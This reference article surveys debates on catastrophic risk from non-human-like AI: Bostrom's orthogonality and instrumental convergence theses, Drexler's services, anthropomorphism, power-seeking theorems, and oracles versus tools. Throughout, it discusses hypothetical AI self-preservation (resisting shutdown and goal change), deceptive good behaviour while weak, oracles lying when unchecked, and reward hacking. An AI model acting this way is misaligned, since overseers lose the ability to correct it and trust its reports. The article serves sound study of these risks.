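# Catastrophic risk from AI systems that are not human-like, and whether it is a separate kind of risk

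## Two meanings of "not human-like"

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause harm on a global scale, up to and including human extinction. Much of the writing about this risk concerns systems that are not human-like, but writers have used that description to mean two different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has in mind an AI that plans and acts as a person does, but for goals that no person would have. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has in mind highly capable software that contains no single mind pursuing goals. A reader who confuses these meanings will misunderstand most of the arguments about whether and why such systems are dangerous.

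### Agents, goals and catastrophes

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on some goal. Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. A very loose one, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. A much stricter one, from 2023, requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

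Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree, grading a system on its autonomy (how far it acts without outside direction), its efficacy (how much it can affect the world), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, one of their examples, chooses its own moves and plays superbly, but it can act only within the game. None of these properties requires a human-like mind. They point out that a robot can find its way around a room without having human-like beliefs about it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make the same point in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk. They say the worry that AI systems will seize power depends on the systems' skill at tasks that help in gaining power, not on consciousness or human-like desires.

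An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but most people have good reason to, because not filing causes trouble that interferes with what they do want. Similarly, Bales and colleagues note that an AI whose final goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. Bostrom's two best-known claims depend on this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

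Bales and colleagues define catastrophe to include globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. The pedestrian deaths caused by self-driving cars are tragic but far smaller in scale. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten human survival or could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. An existential catastrophe also need not kill anyone. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a false utopia, a world that people today might think desirable but in which humanity has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

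### A strange agent, or no agent

In that 2003 essay, Bostrom also explains what he means by an AI that is not like us. He argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have human-like motives or a human-like psyche.

Bostrom gives two examples of inhuman motives, one benign and one not. A superintelligence might have the top goal of serving humanity, with no desire to liberate itself, although humans are rarely willing slaves. Or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. On psyches, he suggests that an artificial intellect might easily avoid some human errors yet make others that no human would make. In all these cases, the system is still an agent. Bostrom allows that specialised superintelligences might think only about a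 restricted set of problems, but he expects a general one to show initiative and make its own plans, and so to be more than a tool.

Bostrom's 2012 paper describes a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Even the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in it. An intelligent alien would be further away, but evolution would have shaped it too, so it would not be very surprising if it had motives related to food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom imagines one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi for ever. He thinks such goals would be easier to build in than human-like values, though he wrote this before companies began training AI on vast quantities of human writing. He also allows for a system so alien that nothing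 in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, but it must still pursue a final goal, so his account covers only agents.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, takes up the same picture but argues that mind-like systems of every sort form a tiny cluster in a wider space of possible intelligent systems. He objects to the habit of modelling advanced AI as a rational agent, one that always picks the action that best serves its goals. That model began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. Replacing the human values with a goal such as making paperclips removes the content of a human mind but keeps its role, because a central agent still surveys the world and decides what to do. Drexler calls this role a "mind-shaped slot", and he sees no reason why capable AI has to fill it.

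Drexler replaces it with a coordinated pool of AI services. An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for a given task with limited time and resources. Together, such services might do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss any task with a human client, design spacecraft and automate the development of the next AI systems. Drexler sees these jobs as not fundamentally different from translating a document or playing a game, which software already does without being considered a mind.

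Drexler suspects that people expect AI to be a mind partly because their assumptions about intelligence come from biology. An evolved creature must exist continuously and act in its own interest, and it learns from its own experience, whereas engineers can start a program when they need it, train it on data pooled from many sources and give it one job. He still accepts that services could combine into an agent, by design or by accident, and he considers an accidental combination a real concern.

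The idea of a powerful process without a mind is older than Drexler's report. Yudkowsky (2006), an early and influential writer on AI risk, described a similar map in the draft of a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Humans occupy a tiny circle within a slightly larger one for all biological life, and both lie within the huge space of minds in general. That space is part of a still larger space of what he calls optimisation processes, systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the space of minds, because it produced eyes and wings without thinking.

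### A grid

It helps to ask two questions separately: is the system an agent, and is it human-like?

| | Human-like | Not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An emulated human brain | A paperclip maximiser |
| Not an agent | A predictor of human text | A route planner |

Brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in fine detail and running the same processes on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Bostrom thinks the copy might inherit the original's motives, though he warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt them. The paperclip maximiser plans at least as well as the emulated brain, but for a goal that no one else cares about.

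A text predictor takes a piece of text and guesses what comes next. Its guesses look human because it learned from text that humans wrote. In its pure form, it is what Drexler calls a fixed function, which turns text into more text and has no goal for what anyone does with the result. Today's language models start out this way, but they are harder to classify because developers train them further and often let them take actions. A route planner searches many possible routes for a short one and displays it. If the driver ignores the route, the planner does nothing to stop her and at most works out a new one.

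Bostrom warns about the top row, where people picture something like the emulated brain when they might get the paperclip maximiser. Drexler's warning is about the bottom row, which he thinks most writing on superintelligence has left out.

The real boundaries are less neat, because agency comes in degrees and "human-like" means different things in different rows. A route planner connected to a car's steering and brakes looks a good deal like an agent, if a narrow one. "Human-like" covers both goals and inner workings for an emulated brain, but only the output for a text predictor, whose inner workings may be as foreign as those of anything in the right-hand column.

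### Anthropomorphism as an error

Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like properties to things that are not human, and people do it with very little prompting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. One explanation, which the paper takes from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator was far less dangerous for our ancestors than missing a real one.

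Bostrom gives everyday examples. Someone waiting for a hot chocolate complains that the vending machine is taking a long time to think about it, and someone else says that the car didn't want to start. These remarks are more or less jokes, but people have made the same mistake seriously. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language models make this mistake more tempting, and that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to avoid it.

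Reading thought into simple machines is one form of the error, and Yudkowsky describes another. Old pulp science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky supposes that the illustrator never asked why a giant insect, with a wholly different evolutionary history, would find her attractive. The woman looked attractive to him, so attractiveness seemed to be a fact about her. Yudkowsky then imagines the illustrator replying that once the insect meets human women, it will surely notice that soft skin is much nicer than a hard shell and change its own tastes. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin.

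The magazine cover is weak evidence about psychology, because an illustrator hired to sell magazines had good reason to draw what readers liked, whatever he believed about insects. Yudkowsky also cites stronger evidence, a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, yet when they retold stories about God, they put him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group made the same mistake, though less strongly, when the same stories were about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors and effectors covering every square centimetre of the earth. This is only one study of how people remember stories, but it suggests that sincerely believing an AI is unlike a person does little to stop people from imagining it as one.

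The mistake can make people too frightened of advanced AI or too relaxed about it. In one version, overworked, unpaid AIs turn on humanity in revenge. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, in the book's online supplement, rejects the revenge argument. It argues that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that underlies vengefulness in people. The same point counts against expecting kindness. Someone who says that a clever enough AI will come to see the value of human life is reasoning much as the illustrator did about soft skin. Yudkowsky considers this error especially dangerous, because people who wrongly believe that a system will be friendly have little reason to hold back from building it. He says biologists made a similar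 mistake before the 1960s, when many expected natural selection to produce nice results and invented elaborate reasons why it would.

The opposite error, which the supplement calls mechanomorphism, is to assume that a "mere machine" cannot do what a person does. In 1989 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Eight years later he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, which had no passion for chess and no desire to prove anything. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the two errors as the same fallacy, since both rest on the assumption that a mind has to work like a human one to work at all. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) makes the related point that people have credited animals with human traits they lack and have also missed traits they have.

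Talking about what a machine wants can be useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals. For example, saying that a chess program "wants" to take a rook is a fair way to predict its next move. But it would be a mistake to infer from this that the program will gloat after taking the rook.

Writers disagree about how far the error of anthropomorphism extends. Drexler thinks even the rational-agent model is anthropomorphic, though writers like Bostrom use it to avoid that error. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point, writing that dividing a system into its capabilities and its motives is a useful way to break down the problem but an anthropomorphic one.

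### When a risk counts as a separate kind

Two systems can work very differently and still pose the same risks. Diesel and petrol engines burn their fuel in different ways, but a lorry with either can run someone over, and the same brakes prevent it. Showing that a system is strange inside is therefore not enough to show that it poses a separate kind of risk. A risk belongs in its own category if it has a different cause, gives different warning signs, and calls for different remedies. These three tests are this reference's own and come from none of the writers above. A risk that passes only some of them is partly separate.

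Suppose that an emulated dictator and a paperclip maximiser each try to take control of a country. The causes differ, since the dictator acts from human ambition and the maximiser needs the country's factories to make paperclips. The warning signs probably differ too, because anyone who knew the original dictator could guess what the copy would try, while nobody has comparable knowledge of the maximiser. But some of the remedies would be the same, such as keeping both systems away from the army. A route planner that sends a thousand lorries over a weak bridge differs from both in cause, warning signs and remedy, though the accident is not a global catastrophe. The planner was not seeking power, monitoring for scheming would have found nothing, and the remedy is to add the bridge's weight limit to the map.

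## Agents with goals unlike ours

Bostrom's argument about alien agents combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason not to assume that a very intelligent machine would share human values, and the instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect trouble from one that doesn't. Critics have disputed both theses and the way he combines them.

The paperclip maximiser is the stock example of such an agent. Bostrom's 2003 essay describes how one could arise by accident, when a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. The machine turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, without any hostility towards people.

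### Any goal with any intelligence

Humans occupy a small cluster on the map of possible minds, which suggests that they are a poor guide to what other minds might want. According to the orthogonality thesis, even very intelligent minds need not end up wanting much the same things if they start from different places on the map.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Intelligence in this sense doesn't determine an agent's goals, because a search for the best plan can serve any purpose. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, the same search will find terrible moves as effectively as it used to find strong ones.

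The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics and still care only about paperclips. Bostrom says this view supports his thesis, but that the thesis could hold without it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or it might plan brilliantly without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argues that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what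 an agent can do.

The thesis is worded with "more or less" because it has exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal in memory, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, concedes that the literal version is false. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. Someone who rejects the rest of the thesis, he argues, would have to believe that no efficient real-world system could pursue some particular goal, that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every motive to succeed would fail to build such a system, and that no training or evolution would ever produce one. Each of these claims is hard to believe about a goal such as making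 paperclips.

### How to predict such an agent

Bostrom describes three ways to predict an AI's behaviour, even if an AI could want almost anything. Designers who are skilled enough can predict that the agent will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied the agent from a human brain, it may have kept that person's motives. If neither applies, one can ask what would be useful to the agent whatever its final goal. This last method works better on smarter agents, which are more likely to notice what is useful, and Bostrom uses it to derive his five convergent instrumental goals.

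An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by surviving, even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to keep its present goals, since a paperclip maximiser that turned into a stamp collector would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals matters even more than survival to software, which can copy itself and change bodies. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. In his 2003 essay, he uses the same reasoning to argue that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, because a true friend wants to go on caring about you.

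Greater intelligence and better technology can help an agent reach its goals, but both also have drawbacks. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer much needs. An agent with good advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Whether a machine is an improvement depends on whose goals it serves, so handloom weavers had sound reasons to oppose mechanised looms.

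The last instrumental goal Bostrom lists is acquiring resources. He argues that even a superintelligence with no rivals would have reason to want more than a modest amount. Most people want far more than they need to live, often for social reasons such as status, but a superintelligence could use spare matter and energy for faster computers, backups and defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to protect it. Expansion would take little of the agent's own resources if it could build self-copying spacecraft, because it would need only one successful launch. This assumes very advanced technology, and Bostrom admits that competition from equally powerful agents could change the calculation in ways that nobody yet understands.

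### Thirty-two paperclips

Giving an agent a modest goal may not stop it from pursuing that goal endlessly. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely sure that it succeeded, because it may have miscounted or one clip may not meet the specification. It keeps checking because a little doubt remains after each check.

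In a made-up example, success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. The agent starts with a doubt of 0.01, meaning a one in a hundred chance that something is wrong. Each check removes 90% of the remaining doubt, because the agent repairs any fault it finds, but also lowers the agent's payoff by 0.0005.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
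| First | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Third | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

With a penalty of 0.0005 per check, the third check would lose more than it gains, so the agent stops after two. Without a penalty, every check would be worth making, and the agent would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do. It would also have a use for any resources that made further checks possible.

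This agent would gain at most 0.01 in total from an endless series of checks, so it would stop if each check used up even a small fixed amount of something it valued. But if it cares only about its 32 paperclips, it will not mind a huge electricity bill, or the loss of a town's farmland to a paperclip-testing laboratory. The designers would have to make it care about the time and resources it uses. Bostrom's footnote is a good argument that limiting the amount an agent wants does not limit the effort it will spend, but it does not show that designers cannot limit the effort too.

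### Danger without malice

An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi could have reason to harm people even if it had no hatred, ambition or wish for freedom. People might switch it off or change its goal, and they use land and energy that it could use for computers. Bostrom says that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, remove threats to itself.

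The agent might also be helpful for years, if cooperating with people was the best way to get more digits. If it later came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". An agent's good behaviour while it is too weak to do otherwise is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong.

An agent can be predictable in some ways without being like us. Someone who knew only that it was intelligent could still guess that it would protect its power supply, but would have little idea how. Similarly, a weak chess player facing a champion can be fairly sure she will lose but cannot predict which moves will beat her.

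If Bostrom is right, a paperclip maximiser and an emulated dictator would, despite their different final goals, share some warning signs, such as quietly gathering money and computing power or resisting correction.

### Whether strange goals are likely

Bostrom is careful to say that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give an AI any particular goal. He also believes that strange goals would be easier to build in than human values, but this is a claim about engineering that the thesis does not support. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which a modest claim that hostile AI is possible is replaced by a much bolder claim about how likely it is.

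Armstrong accepts that real designers will use specific methods with specific goals in mind. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bales and colleagues suggest that arguments about power-seeking would improve with more detail about the goals that future systems are likely to have, given their training and their makers' intentions.

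Training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and learned to keep scoring by steering in circles instead of winning the race. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

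These examples show that a system can end up with goals its designers didn't intend, but not how far the goals of a far more capable system would stray. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned without being dangerous. A catastrophe requires an agent that would accept the permanent loss of human control to achieve its goals. Thorstad thinks the known failures fall far short of this and mostly involve very simple systems. He also argues that today's language models understand morality too well to make such crude mistakes, though a model could understand a value without holding it.

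### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but the first is about general intelligence, like a person's but greater, which a machine would need to escape human control. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

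Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. If it could think only about the game, it would be harmless. To become a threat, it would have to think about the wider world and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a program that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so they argue that a system that outdoes people in every field should be able to do so too.

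Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could reflect on its goals but would rarely change them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips that would result, so it keeps its current goal. The machine can also consider the claim that killing people is bad, but it would reject that claim as false by its own standards, because rejecting such claims is part of being intelligent.

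Häggström allows for unusual cases in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. An even more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then agree, because changing its goal would leave more paperclips than refusing.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* questions the more general idea that a rational agent will protect its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to do what is needed to get something it wants. This may be correct about what rationality strictly requires, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what agents will do, because an agent decides whether to drop a goal while it still has it.

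A better objection to Häggström's reply is that real systems might not have one clear final goal to use as a standard. Bostrom himself says the argument for stable goals need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal. An AI with equally muddled goals might well revise them, as Müller and Cannon expect, but not necessarily for the better. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them. Bales and colleagues note that people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without first undergoing a moral transformation. This seems the strongest reply to Müller and Cannon's view, because it doesn't depend on any theory of goals. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe.

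### Useful, but worth pursuing?

Gallow (2024) argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom is wrong to infer that an agent will probably pursue resources from the claim that resources would help it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would take up his time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way to develop advanced technology.

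Gallow rejects the possible answer that getting rich would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the AI's desires, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

Gallow then tests the convergence thesis by imagining an AI called Sia whose desires are random. Every way the world might turn out gets a score for how much she would like it. The scores are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to fall above it as below. He proves that in a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to choose either. Knowing that she is intelligent therefore doesn't help us predict whether she would choose to acquire resources in such a decision.

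With more options or several steps, three biases appear. First, if the scores also follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia is somewhat more likely to pick acts with predictable results. An act with many possible outcomes gets an average of their scores, which will usually be middling, so a guaranteed outcome has a better chance of being her favourite. Second, she leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she now prefers. The three possible outcomes are changing her desires and getting the first prize, keeping them and getting the first, and keeping them and getting the second. If all three scores come from the same distribution, she has two chances in three of keeping her desires. Third, for a similar reason, she leans towards acts that leave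 her more choices later.

Gallow gives an example in which the last of these biases, which sounds like a taste for power, leads an agent to do nearly the opposite of seeking it. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that it gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

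Even so, his results are not very comforting. He also proves that, when Sia has *n* options in a one-off decision, she will choose any given one with a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With three options, that minimum is 25%, which would be appalling if one of them were to exterminate humanity. With ten options, the minimum falls to about 0.2%, although the true probability could be higher.

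The assumption of random desires is the weakest part of the analysis. Someone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one about as much, but Gallow's model treats the two desires as unrelated. Sia therefore doesn't have a goal in the usual sense, in which more of something is better. Bales and colleagues add that real systems will not draw their desires at random from all possible ones. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow asked his critics which probabilities they would use instead, since he had chosen the most natural reading of the orthogonality thesis. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the two theses are enough by themselves, but it is much weaker against someone who has a separate reason to expect an AI to want as much as possible of something.

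An agent that wants something may not do everything it can to get it. Thorstad says that he likes being paid every month but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power but don't usually try to wipe out all their rivals. Both examples involve agents with some concern for others, which a pure paperclip maximiser lacks. These comparisons are therefore reassuring only if real AI systems turn out to have several goals, including at least a little regard for people.

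### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to express part of this debate mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between a finite set of states, each with a reward, and always follows the policy that earns the most reward. They define a state's power, roughly, as the average reward such an agent could earn from there, across many possible sets of rewards. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3.

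In the main example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, while the two rooms together have three states where it can stay forever. If any set of rewards is shuffled among the states, the best place to stay will usually be in one of the rooms, because the rooms have more such places. Turner and colleagues prove that, for at least half of the shuffles, an agent that maximises its average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises this to at least three-quarters, which is consistent with three of the four places to stay being in the rooms.

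The theorems respond well to the charge that people expect an AI to resist shutdown only because they anthropomorphise it, since the proof doesn't rely on any human instinct. But the theorems assume a perfect agent and give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, whereas real training produces imperfect agents and favours some rewards over others. The step from perfect agents to trained ones was left for later work, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), takes it up. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

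Thorstad objects to predicting what an agent will do by counting the states it could reach. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. By the same theorem, most shuffles now favour Dreamland. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or the number of states is weak evidence of what a real agent would do. Thorstad also uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. His objection seems right, because the theorems give no reason to think that training picks goals in anything like the way a shuffle does.

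### Goals that come to an end

Drexler accepts the orthogonality thesis and uses it to argue that a superintelligent system need not seek power. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a superintelligent system can have a small goal that power would not help it reach. Google's translation system, one of his examples, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and this would still be true if the system were far more intelligent. Gathering resources for the future would waste effort, so developers trying to make the system efficient would train that behaviour out.

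Drexler argues that instrumental convergence applies only to goals with no natural limit in scope or time. He thinks that practically every useful task has such limits, including developing and upgrading other AI systems. An economy may still drift towards better technology and more resources, because useful products survive and spread. Drexler calls these drifts tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and says it is a mistake to infer from them that the economy has a will.

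Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips is a partial reply, since its agent has an apparently small goal but no reason to stop working on it. Drexler is aware of this problem and recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky saying, around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible chess might convert everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. But Drexler's services have limits on time and resources as well as on the task. These limits are like the penalty for each check in the paperclip example, which made the agent stop after two checks.

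The other reply is that the orthogonality thesis allows large goals as well as small ones. Drexler himself describes a system with internet access whose goal is to bring as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to bring the price down. This goal has no natural limit, and it is easy to think of people who would want it carried out. Drexler has a good case that highly intelligent systems need not seek power, but whether they will depends on what people ask them to do.

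## Tools and question-answering systems

People could use a very intelligent machine only for advice, as they use a route planner, and make the decisions themselves. Supporters think this removes much of the danger Bostrom describes, because a machine with no goals has no use for power. Critics reply that working out very good advice may itself involve dangerous planning, and that people may be unable to judge it.

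### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides possible superintelligent systems into four types. The right-hand column shows what each might do about a disease.

| Type | Bostrom's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Explains which drug would cure it |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Makes the drug and stops |
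| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-range goals without waiting for commands | Works on public health for as long as it runs |
| Tool | Is not designed to pursue goals | Calculates how strongly each candidate drug binds to its target |

Other writers use "tool AI" a little differently, for a system that works out and displays information or plans but doesn't carry them out.

Oracles, genies and sovereigns can imitate one another. An oracle could write instructions for anything a genie would do, or write the program for a genie. A genie that receives only questions is in effect an oracle. Bostrom concludes that the types differ mainly in which precautions are possible. Engineers can "box" an oracle, so that it affects the world only through a narrow channel such as a screen, but a genie needs more access to do its job. Bostrom thinks a stop button would make up for this only in mild failures,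 because a genie whose final goal was to complete its current command would ignore an order to stop.

Even a boxed oracle could cause trouble if it had the wrong goal. If its goal were to answer as many questions correctly as possible, it would have reason to steer people towards asking easy questions. Bostrom suggests giving it the goal of answering one question and then shutting down, after which the operators reset it for the next question. They could also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, and read the answers only if they all agree, because it would be hard for them to coordinate on the same lie.

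An oracle that nobody trusts could still be useful for mathematics, since a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. In other fields, people might have to check a random sample of the answers. But a dishonest oracle might tell the truth only when it expected that people could check.

None of these precautions protects the world from the oracle's owner, who would gain enormous power if the system worked perfectly. Designers could in principle build a sovereign that favoured nobody and resisted anyone who tried to take it over. Bostrom therefore does not rank the types by safety, although he finds the oracle attractive.

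In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, suggests separating two questions that these types combine: how far a system acts on preferences, and how much say people have in what it does. An oracle might be an agent whose goal is to answer correctly, or it might have no goals. A system can also run unsupervised without being an agent. Grace's example is an AI that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into accurate, engaging books without trying to achieve anything else.

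### A Google Maps for everything

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A reader reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

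Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. If he doesn't like the route it displays, he can change the settings and look again. The software gains nothing by tricking him into taking a particular route.

He had sketched a more general version a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) includes the emails as well as the call. In plain English, the program looks like this:

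```
work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome from a fixed set of data
    score the outcome by what the user wants
    keep the action if it has the best score so far
show the user the best action and its consequences
```

An agent could use the same program with a different last line, one that carries out the best action. Karnofsky argues that as long as the last line only displays the action, nothing in the program instructs it to bring anything about, and there is no reason to expect deception. The program might still rank a bad option first because it misunderstood the user. He also distinguishes his tool from a boxed oracle, which is confined because it might want to get out, on the grounds that the tool has no wants.

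Some of Karnofsky's critics said that a tool would have to act to gather data, or that any AI able to improve itself would become an agent. He replied that a tool could display a proposal for collecting more data and leave the decision to people. He also said that a process for improving the tool could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

Tallinn worried mainly about how easily someone could turn the tool into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then send whatever it returned. Karnofsky agreed that such a simple loop would probably be enough, though he wasn't certain it could achieve as much as a capable, well-funded person.

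### Solutions that nobody intended

Bostrom replies that ordinary software is safe because it is weak, not because it has no goals of its own. It often fails to do what its programmers intended, but it is too weak for these failures to threaten humanity. Its safety is therefore little evidence that a powerful system would be safe.

A conventional programmer has to understand a task well enough to write out every step. With AI methods, the programmer can instead write a test for success and have a search process look for something that passes. The results can be strange. In one of Bostrom's examples, researchers used a search modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, a part that engineers considered indispensable. When the researchers examined the successful design, they first concluded that it shouldn't work. It had turned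 the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

In another experiment, researchers bred flour beetles for small populations. The beetles became less fertile, but they also ate one another more.

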